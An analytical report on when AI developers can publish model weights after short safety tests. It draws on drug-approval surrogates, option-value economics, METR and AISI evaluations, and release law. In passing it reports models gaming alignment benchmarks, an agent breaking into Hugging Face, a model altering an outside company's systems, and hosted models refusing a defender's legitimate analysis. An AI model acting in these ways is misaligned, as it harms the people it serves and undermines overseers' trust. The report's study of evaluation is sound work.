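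Between 1992 and 2019, the FDA granted 194 approvals of cancer drugs based on surrogate measures. Sixty-four of these used a surrogate for the first time in that type of cancer. The surrogate's documented correlation with survival was high in only three of the 64, medium in one and poor in ten. Studies disagreed about another 11, and the remaining 39 had no documented correlation at all. Medical researchers have a good method for checking surrogates, but the FDA has often approved drugs without using it.

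In October 2026, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) brought a statistician's version of this method to AI testing. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when a company can change a product built on a language model after checking it only with offline tests, which do not involve real users. The usual alternative is an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one. Schultzberg treats each product change like a drug trial, with one effect on the offline score and another on what users do.

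Companies often check an offline test by comparing its results with human judgements of the same answers, or by checking that it ranks whole models in the same order as people do. Neither check shows whether a change that raises the score will improve the outcome. Schultzberg proves that a test can fully explain the outcome for individual users and still fail to predict which changes will help. The reverse can also happen, where a test predicts this well but explains individual outcomes poorly.

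A good offline test can look poor when checked against past records, because the measured effects on the offline score and the real outcome both contain random error. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the true R² is 0.6, but it is only 0.24 in the raw data. Subtracting the known error gives a value close to the true one. Developers can then use the corrected relationship to set a rule for when to release a change, reject it or run an A/B test. In the same example, a change must raise the offline score by about 2.9 percentage points before the chance that it fails to improve the real outcome drops to 10%, and only about a fifth of changes are clear enough to release or reject without an A/B test.

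Many companies use a language model to grade answers. If the grader is biased, grading more answers makes the result more precise but does not correct the bias. Schultzberg gives an example in which a change improves the quality of answers by 2 points, but the grader is 3 points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version. The measured effect is a drop of 0.25 points.

Schultzberg tried the method on experiments by the news site Upworthy, which had shown readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the real outcome was how often readers clicked. Across 183 comparisons, the corrected R² was 0.023, so the ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in clicks. An editor could have confidently chosen a headline from its rating alone only if the rating improved by 134 points on a 100-point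 scale, so every headline would have needed an A/B test.

This does not show that safety benchmarks are equally poor. The low figure is not very surprising, because clear headlines do not necessarily attract clicks, and the groups of similar headlines were too small to show whether the ratings worked better for some kinds of headline. The paper is more useful for showing that, before using a score in place of an outcome, a developer would need many past cases that resemble the new one, with both the score and the outcome for each.

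Nobody has enough evidence to predict severe harm from an AI model's test results, partly because such harm is rare. If one release in 100 led to a disaster, a record of 200 releases would contain about two disasters, far too few to show how test results relate to harm. The harm is also hard to trace, because investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. The outcome also depends on the defenders, so two equally capable models released a year apart could do very different amounts of damage.

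Past models may also be a poor guide to new ones. A relationship between scores and harm found in models that could barely use a command line may not hold for models that can run a whole attack. And if developers withhold the models with the worst scores, nobody learns what those models would have done. Schultzberg describes the same gap in evidence at companies that stop running A/B tests on changes with good scores, and recommends testing a random sample of those changes to check that the scores still predict the outcome. Developers can't run the same check on dangerous models, because they would have to publish some of them at random.

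Training can also raise a model's test scores without making it safer. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

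Tests that more closely resemble real misuse are a better guide to the harm a model could cause. Measuring how much a model helps novices with laboratory work is more informative than a biology quiz, as is testing whether it can find flaws in real software rather than solve hacking puzzles. These tests still measure harm only indirectly, and they take longer, which is why short tests usually rely on quizzes and puzzles.

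### Why findings age

A correct finding about a model's capabilities can become outdated after release, even though the published weights never change. A capability test measures the weights together with the tools, instructions and computing budget that the testers used, and all of those can improve. Someone can also train the model further, perhaps using answers from a newer, stronger model. If a developer tests a model properly in March and finds no dangerous hacking ability, that finding may no longer hold by December.

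Falling costs have a similar effect because they let people make more attempts. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose an attack costs $1,000 per attempt and works 1% of the time. Someone with $10,000 can make ten attempts and has about a 10% chance of at least one success. If the cost falls 13-fold, the same money buys 130 attempts and the chance rises to 73%.

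That example overstates the change for a single set of weights. Epoch's figure includes savings from switching to newer models that do the same work more cheaply, while an old model gets cheaper to run only as chips and software improve. If the cost of running it fell to a third in a year, the chance of success would rise to about 26%, still more than twice the chance on release day.

AI models' hacking ability has improved so fast in 2026 that tests have become outdated within months. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

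The institute then built harder networks. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a route open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

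The results show how quickly a reassuring comparison goes out of date. In the first half of 2026, a developer could have said that the best hosted models couldn't break into a well-secured network unaided, but by December that was false. The results don't show that an old model became more dangerous after release, because these were new models.

Forecasts of progress have also proved too low. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes how AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too. Over a year, the length would grow nearly three-fold at the first rate and nearly six-fold at the second.

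In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models lagged the leading hosted models on hacking tasks by six to ten months, and the gap was narrower in its later tests. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in hosted models' abilities. But a developer preparing to publish weights should assume that a comparison with today's hosted models will soon be out of date.

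The four claims go out of date at different rates. A claim that a model did something once stays true. A failure to find an ability becomes less informative as tools improve, because a new search might find it. "No better than model M" can become false if further training helps the new model more than it helps M. It can also stay true but stop mattering once people can download something much stronger than either. A claim about total risk goes out of date most easily, because it depends on the tools, the costs, the misusers and the defenders.

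A model can become less worrying over time if defenders fix the flaws it is good at finding, or if a stronger public model makes its added risk negligible. But a developer can't count on these changes happening before the harmful ones.

### What METR thinks tests can prove

METR has tested many models before release but does not treat those tests as sufficient. Its tests of Mythos 5 were consistent with steady progress from earlier models, as was a little further evidence from Anthropic. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

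METR relied even more on the developer's information when it assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1. In September, METR (2026) explained that it based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic and what was known about earlier models. Anthropic's information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also had access to the model for ten business days, but used its own tests only to complement the other evidence. This approach makes sense when time is short, because a developer has already run far more tests than outsiders could repeat in two weeks, but it makes the reliability of the conclusion depend on the information the developer chooses to share.

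In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is "much more promising" for risks from misalignment than assessing one model when it goes public. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and an assessor who returns every few months can notice when an earlier finding is out of date. Regular assessment can't replace testing before the release of an open-weight model, because the weights are already public by the second assessment.

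Reviewers can accept a conclusion while doubting the evidence for it, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

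That last doubt matters most to anyone reading a clean result. If a method would produce the same reassuring report whether the risk was low or high, the report is not evidence of low risk. In the earlier example, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the chance of danger was low, but mostly because their initial estimate was already low, not because of what the company's tests added.

METR's review was fairly quick and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing it.

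METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low for the models of mid-July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited still holds after someone removes its safeguards, but the evidence for it goes out of date. Each new model needs new evidence that it is not capable enough to cause serious harm, and an old model needs new evidence once people have found better ways to use it.

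### Why short tests are still worth running

Short tests are good at finding common faults. If a model misbehaves in one run out of five, about the rate at which Mythos 5 went out of bounds, there is about a 1% chance that 20 independent runs will all be clean. Such a fault would affect many users, and a team can find it in an afternoon. AISI's 43 runs were enough to reveal a serious problem with the model and another with the test. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests.

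An alarm can also be useful before anyone is sure it is correct, because a developer can take precautions without waiting for a definitive test. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model is at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. While its Astra model was still in development, OpenAI reported that the model's preliminary results were strong enough that the company could not rule out this level. OpenAI responded by testing its safeguards harder and strengthening its security. It has since rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI regards the Zero Energy results as support for that rating.

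Some demanding tests are now quick and cheap to run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9. Building the simulated network took far longer, but testers can reuse it for the next model. They can also use their computing time more carefully with optstop, a free tool from AISI that keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is already precise. The stopping rule has to be based on precision, because a team that stops as soon as it likes the result will make its model look safer than it is.

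Even the rushed test in the earlier example would stop 20 of the 50 dangerous models if developers acted on every alarm. It would raise 115 alarms, or about six for each dangerous model stopped. Most of those alarms would delay a safe model by a few weeks for more testing, which is reasonable because nobody can recall a model after publication.

A clean result from a short test can give false confidence, which is the main argument against short tests. A company that would have kept a model private for another month might publish it after three days of testing because nothing turned up. The test would then have made matters worse, even if every score was correct. The fault is in how the company uses the result. If it had decided in advance to publish only when the chance of danger was below 2%, the clean result from the rushed test would not have been enough, because it still left a 3.4% chance.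 The company would have had to keep testing or keep the weights private.

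## Deciding whether to release, wait or release in stages

In the earlier example, a developer whose rushed test found nothing dangerous still faced a 3.4% chance that its model was dangerous. It could publish the weights immediately, keep them private and test for another month, or let people use the model on its own servers while it does that testing. Economists worked out the logic of such choices in the 1970s while studying decisions about wilderness.

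### Why an open choice has value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied irreversible decisions. Suppose a landowner can permanently develop a tract of wild land now, or preserve it and decide again later. Nobody yet knows how much people will value wild land in the future. If the owner will learn more about this over time, preserving the land for now is worth more than an average forecast suggests, because the owner can still act on what they learn. Economists call this extra worth quasi-option value. The OECD lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible commitment, and a chance to learn more.

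Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Write θ for the unknown fact, B for the benefit in the second period, and E for the average over everything θ might turn out to be. An owner who preserves the land and learns θ before choosing again can expect

E[ max( B(preserve, θ), B(develop, θ) ) ]

An owner who preserves the land but settles the later choice today, using averages, can expect

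max( E[B(preserve, θ)], E[B(develop, θ)] )

The first amount is never smaller than the second, because choosing the better option in each case can't do worse than choosing one option for every case. The difference is the quasi-option value. It appears even if the owner isn't cautious and cares only about the average result.

Fisher points out that waiting is valuable only if the decision-maker will learn something and can still act on it. A developer gains nothing from delaying release by a month if it runs no tests in that time, or if it will publish the weights regardless of the results.

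The result is best established for all-or-nothing choices, such as publishing weights. Economists have disagreed about how widely it holds when someone can choose how much to invest. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the exceptions are probably rare in practice. Even for all-or-nothing choices, large enough losses from delay can outweigh the value of waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, similarly argues that a firm should generally want more than a positive expected return before it makes an investment it can't reverse.

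### One more month of testing

Suppose that publishing a safe model is worth 10 to society and publishing a dangerous one costs 200. A model that stays private is worth 0. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier example, where the rushed test gave a clean result for 885 models, of which 30 were dangerous. The average value of publishing now is

(855 × 10 − 30 × 200) ÷ 885 ≈ 2.9

This is positive, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits favours publishing. But suppose another month of testing would catch half of the remaining dangerous models and never wrongly flag a safe one. The developer would keep 15 dangerous models private and publish the other 15 along with the safe ones:

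(855 × 10 − 15 × 200) ÷ 885 ≈ 6.3

The extra month adds about 3.4, which is the quasi-option value in this example. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that.

The benefit lost by delaying release depends largely on how long the model would stay useful. If its benefits would arrive evenly over ten months, until newer models replaced it, a one-month delay would lose about 1 unit of benefit. If it would be out of date after three months, the same delay would lose about 3.2 units, and there would be almost nothing to gain from waiting.

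Now suppose the developer could publish at once, run the same tests during the first month, and withdraw the model if they found a problem. A dangerous model caught this way causes a loss of 20 instead of 200, because it was available for only a month. Publishing now is then worth about 5.9, and testing first adds only 0.3. Waiting was valuable almost entirely because nobody can recall published weights.

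The next table changes one assumption at a time, again for a release that nobody can withdraw. The last column compares testing for another month with the better of publishing now and never publishing.

| Change to the example | Publish now | Publish if another month of tests is clean | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.9 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| The first test was the thorough one, leaving a 1.7% chance of danger | 6.4 | 8.1 | 1.7 |
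| A dangerous release costs 100 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| A dangerous release costs 400 | −3.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| A dangerous release costs 1,000 | −24.2 | −7.3 | 0 |
| The extra tests catch only 10% of dangerous models | 2.9 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| The extra tests also block 10% of safe models | 2.9 | 5.3 | 2.4 |

The gain peaks at about 4.8, when the harm from a dangerous release is set at 285 and publishing now would be worth nothing on average, then falls as the harm increases. If the harm is set at 1,000, the developer should keep the weights private both before and after a clean month of testing, so the extra tests cannot change its decision. The tests would have to catch at least 72% of dangerous models for a clean result to justify publication.

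The least certain input is the share of dangerous models that the extra month of testing would catch. A developer that decides to wait should spend the month on methods it had to skip in the first round, such as specialist training or better agent tools, because repeating the same tests may miss the same faults.

The example also counts benefits and losses to everyone, which a company would not do. If the developer kept the whole benefit of 10 but bore only a twentieth of the harm, it would gain about 0.2 from another month of testing, rather than 3.4. Almost any commercial cost of delay would exceed that. A company can therefore sincerely report that waiting was not worth it when it would have been worth it for everyone else.

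### How far open-weight models trail

One objection to waiting is that somebody else will soon publish an equally capable model, so a delay achieves little. The best evidence on timing is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which matched each leading open-weight model with a hosted model that performed about as well on hacking tests, then counted the months between their release dates.

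| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable hosted model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

AISI concluded that the best open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network attack than a hosted model released seven months earlier, which had not been among the best at hacking. AISI regards the network attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer simulated networks than tasks.

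The true gap may be slightly smaller, because the testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either version of Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The estimate covers only hacking, and estimates of the general gap vary more. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the general gap at 4 to 8 months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI analysis that found a gap of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

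If a developer's model matches the best hosted ones, publishing its weights now could make that level of hacking ability openly available months earlier than otherwise. AISI describes those months as preparation time, in which defenders who can use the hosted models have a chance to fix their systems. Waiting a month preserves a substantial part of that time. But a developer only slightly ahead of the best open-weight model may preserve none by waiting a month, because a competitor may catch up within weeks.

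The gap also reflects developers' choices, and it would close immediately if a company published the weights of a leading hosted model.

### The case against waiting, and some replies

While a model's weights stay private, the people who most need it may have no access to anything like it. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-download site. The company's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but they refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2 on its own machines, going through more than 17,000 of the attacker's recorded actions. Running the model locally also kept sensitive evidence inside the company.

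The incident shows that open-weight models can be useful to defenders in an emergency. It is weaker evidence against delaying a new release, because the team used a model that was already public. Commey also suggests that hospitals, utilities and similar organisations could keep a vetted, unpublished model on their own servers or get emergency permission from a hosting company.

Commey mathematically models a more general worry, that secrecy may delay defenders more than attackers. A government agency or a large criminal group might steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, or buy access through an intermediary. A small hospital can do none of these. Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant average rate, λ per year. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is then e^(−λt), which is also the share of the AI model's usefulness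 that publication would add for that group.

In Commey's starting figures, λ, the yearly rate at which a group finds a substitute for the unreleased model, is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year without a release, about 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so publication would help a larger share of the defenders. If the rates were instead 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication would add 3.7 times as much for the attackers as for the defenders.

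Neither calculation is enough to decide whether to publish. Casual misusers usually have no substitute, so a release gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. Defenders who have the model are no safer until they have found a flaw, tested a fix and installed it.

Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, giving defenders early access in 31%, keeping the model hosted in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities. The share for keeping the model hosted rose to 32% when Commey widened the range of assumptions and fell to 8% when he narrowed it. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured how quickly attackers or defenders find substitutes. The comparison is most useful as a list of what a developer should try to find out before claiming that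 a delay or a release protects people.

In the worked example, waiting can still be better for society even if somebody else will publish anyway. Suppose a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, so the developer's own release would add only a tenth of both the benefit and the harm. Publishing now is then worth 0.29 and publishing after another month of testing is worth 0.63, a gain of 0.34. Society still gains from waiting if the loss from the delay shrinks as well, as it should when users have an alternative. The developer's commercial loss may not shrink, because the developer could lose its lead.

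The argument also depends on a forecast of what other developers will do. If two developers each publish because they expect the other to, both forecasts come true even though neither release was inevitable. A model that people can already download is much better evidence than a rumour about a competitor's plans. The exemption suggested earlier, for models no more capable than one already available, therefore requires the developer to name a published model and test it.

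Delaying a release may also benefit less careful competitors. A company that tests for an extra month loses users to one that didn't, and developers may then build their products on the less carefully tested model. This most hurts smaller companies whose reputation depends on being briefly in the lead. But a careful company's release doesn't remove the careless company's model from the internet, and it gives people looking for a model to misuse a second option.

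Competition between developers is a better argument for shared rules than for skipping tests. Özcan and colleagues point out that developers have no common standard for releasing weights, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If all developers had to test for a month before release, none would fall behind the others by testing.

### Releasing in stages

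A staged release widens access in steps, and the developer can stop at any of them. This addresses a weakness in the basic argument for waiting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Some facts about an AI model appear only when people use it, so a developer that keeps the model entirely private will not learn them, however long it waits.

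Running the model on a server lets the developer learn from real use without giving up the weights. In the worked example, this is the release that the developer could withdraw. The developer could host the model for a month, keep testing, and then publish the weights unless it finds a problem. This plan is worth 5.9 if the hosted month is as useful to people as having the weights, compared with 2.9 for publishing now. It is also better than testing in private if a month's delay reduces the release's value by more than 0.3. Hosting is less useful to people who need the weights, such as hospitals that cannot send patient records to another company.

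Thinking Machines, whose assessment of Inkling is described above, explained the purpose of each kind of access. The last column adds what a developer is unlikely to learn from each kind.

| Kind of access | What it can teach | What it is unlikely to teach |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders use the hosted model | Which flaws it finds in real systems, and how long they take to fix | How people who intend harm would use it |
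| Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the company's servers | Whether customised versions can detect and block attacks | What people would train it to do if the host could not see or stop them |
| Vetted safety researchers examine its internal workings | How its safeguards fail, and what it can do after deliberate retraining | How often ordinary users would try to misuse it |
| The public uses it under monitoring | Common kinds of misuse, and faults too rare to appear in short tests | What happens once the filters and monitoring are gone |

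Monitored public access can greatly increase the amount of evidence. By the rule of three, 300,000 independent conversations without a particular failure would put its rate below about 1 in 100,000, which a ten-day test could not establish. But the host has to be able to recognise the failure, and serious misusers may avoid a service that records what they do, since they can wait for the weights. A month without detected failures is therefore good evidence about ordinary use but not about serious misuse.

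Early access for defenders has a different limit, because it helps only if they act in time. Commey derives the chance that a selected defender installs its protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish their work, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey's starting figures are 2.5 for μ, so defenders take about five months on average, and 0.95 for λ. A one-month head start then succeeds about 18% of the time and a six-month one about 60%. No head start, however long, succeeds more than 72% of the time, because some attackers find a substitute first. If defenders take two years and attackers take three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

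A developer should decide when to end an early-access period by what defenders have done, such as how many important systems they have patched, and not only by a set date. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could prepare in this way.

The time between announcing a model and publishing its weights has varied widely. Commey counts 264 days for the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019. The weights of Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came out on the day each model was announced. The Chinese company Moonshot opened a hosted version of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. Even then, few people could run the model themselves, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips.

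Eleven days is enough to notice common faults but probably not to investigate them, let alone give defenders a useful head start. Moonshot had already announced that the weights would be out by the end of July. Promising a publication date makes it harder for a developer to stop, and the hosted period then becomes a countdown to publication. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a warning from earlier research that proceeding in steps preserves a choice only if the possible loss is limited and the later decision is still open.

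Thinking Machines proposes moving between stages by choosing the most open option the evidence supports. The process need not end with the publication of the weights. A model that is too risky today might become acceptable once defenders have caught up. The company wants the stages to move quickly enough for the lessons to remain relevant. It acknowledges that defenders need access to capable models, but that each time access widens, more people who might misuse the models get it too.

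Thinking Machines has not yet specified how much evidence its rule requires at each step, how to treat uncertainty, what should halt the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready, though it plans to publish more detail. Two people could therefore disagree about whether a clean result that leaves a 3.4% chance of danger "supports" publishing. A developer can reduce this ambiguity by setting a limit on the remaining chance of danger for each stage in advance, with the strictest limit for publishing the weights, the one step it can't reverse.

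The developer should also write down what would make it reconsider. Commey suggests reopening the decision when a competitor publishes comparable weights, when the cost of running models falls substantially, when people are found removing safeguards, or when defenders fail to install the protection they promised. A competitor's release could favour publication, and a failure to install the promised protection should usually delay it.

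### What the law requires before release

As of December 2026, a developer that waits before publishing weights usually does so by choice. The American framework, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 set no fixed waiting period.

| Rule | Tests before release | Time before release | Does it reach open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | Government tests of hacking ability, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days of government access, voluntary | Unclear |
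| EU AI Act | Required for models with "systemic risk" | No fixed period | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Large developers must disclose their methods and results | No fixed period | Yes |

**United States.** The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency identifies these models with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a covered model with other trusted partners. The period is therefore tied to a limited early release, not to the public launch. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed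 up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

The order explicitly gives no authority for mandatory licensing or approval, but critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress calls it voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. MacCarthy (2026) notes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that companies that refuse to cooperate face the threat of export controls.

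The order does not mention open weights, and reports have conflicted on whether the framework covers open-weight models. On August 5, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people who said the framework would not apply to them. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reported a narrower provision, under which nothing in the framework restricts open models once they have been released. By August 13, the White House was preparing to include open-weight models, according to *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026).

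Outsiders cannot easily check which account is right. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November, the administration refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A developer of open-weight models would have to ask the government whether the framework covers it.

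An exemption for open-weight models would leave out the releases that are hardest to correct. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose hosted Muse Spark 1.1 model reached and altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less thoroughly. He answers the usual objection, that a ban on a dangerous open-weight model would be unenforceable, by arguing that most people get models from large download sites and cloud companies, which American law can reach. Dealing with servers elsewhere would take international cooperation. A ban would reduce casual use more than determined misuse, as takedowns do today.

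A voluntary framework also has little influence over Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open-weight models. A lobbyist quoted by Axios said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes this commitment as a continuation of self-regulation.

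The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models sold or given away in the EU. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights under an open licence can exempt a developer from some paperwork, but not if the model has systemic risk.

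These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them with fines. The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code covers both open-weight and hosted models but puts more emphasis on safeguards and documentation before release for open-weight models, because they are so hard to monitor afterwards. The code's guidance is that testers need 20 business days for most evaluations, which a developer that starts early can allow without postponing the launch.

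California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. The law counts letting others copy or modify a model as deployment, so it also applies to published weights.

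SB 53 does not require particular tests or let the state block a release. A company could comply by disclosing that it tested for three days, though the disclosure might embarrass it. The law's future depends partly on Congress. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

China's rules focus on services offered to the public within the country. Commey explains that some of these services must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, while research and internal uses fall outside the rules' stated scope. A Chinese developer can therefore face more official scrutiny for opening a chatbot at home than for publishing weights that people download abroad, and the Chinese government cannot recall those copies.

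## How to label a provisional finding

A developer that publishes weights after a short test also has to tell people what the test found. Most readers will see only a sentence or two, on a download page or at the top of a model card. Those sentences have to state the result and the chance that later work will overturn it. American drug companies face the same problem when the FDA grants accelerated approval, and the agency has rules for the wording.

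### What a drug label must include

When a drug gains accelerated approval on a surrogate measure, FDA regulations require the company to describe the limits of the drug's usefulness and any uncertainty about its expected benefits. The FDA's *Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2019) recommends that this description mention accelerated approval by name, identify the measurement behind it, and explain that the approval may depend on later trials. One of the sample sentences is "This indication is approved under accelerated approval based on tumor response rate," where "indication" means an approved use.

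The caveat should come directly after the approved use, without its own heading, and again in the summary at the front of the label. A doctor who looks up what the drug is for will then find the caveat too.

The FDA accepts that naming the surrogate measure may be enough to convey the uncertainty. A cancer specialist may know that tumour response is different from survival, but many patients will not. In some cases the FDA also wants the company to name the outcome that nobody has shown, as in "An improvement in survival or disease-related symptoms have not been established." AI developers could use a similar sentence, because it rules out the conclusion readers are most likely to jump to.

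Drug companies have to revise the label as evidence arrives. After a successful confirmatory study, they remove or change the caveats and describe the new results. If the FDA withdraws approval for one use of a drug that stays on sale for others, the company must remove anything from the label that implies approval for that use. The agency can also require a warning about the withdrawn use, since some doctors may keep prescribing the drug for it.

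Some companies have not followed the guidance, which is not binding. *Researchers call on FDA to get tough on accelerated approval labeling* (Al-Faruque, 2023) describes a study that found departures from the guidance for more than 10% of drugs with accelerated approval. The researchers wanted the FDA to respond with meetings, warning letters or fines.

A label can also follow the guidance and still leave out a great deal. Drug companies draft the labels and the FDA reviews them. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that labels for new cancer drugs included fewer than half of the uncertainties that the FDA's own reviewers considered important. The rest were in review documents that can run to hundreds of pages. An AI company could easily do the same, keeping its ethics committee's serious doubts in a file and including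 few of them in the model card.

### What patients and doctors understand

Even a complete label may not help if readers do not know what accelerated approval is. For *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 American women with breast cancer. Nearly all knew that the FDA approves cancer drugs, but few knew that it has different approval pathways. Many took approval to mean that a drug was safe and effective or that its benefits outweighed its risks. Others assumed that an approved drug helps most people or works better than the standard treatment.

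Once the interviewer raised the trade-off, the women readily weighed faster access against firmer evidence. They accepted more uncertainty when no other treatment existed or when a drug promised a very large benefit. Many compared taking an approved drug of uncertain benefit to joining a clinical trial. But they had not realized from the word "approved" that a drug's benefit was still uncertain.

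Forrest and colleagues recruited through breast cancer support groups and chose participants for variety, so the study cannot show how common these views are. Nineteen of the 30 had a college or graduate degree, and people who join support groups may know more about their disease than other patients. If so, awareness of the pathways could be even lower among patients in general.

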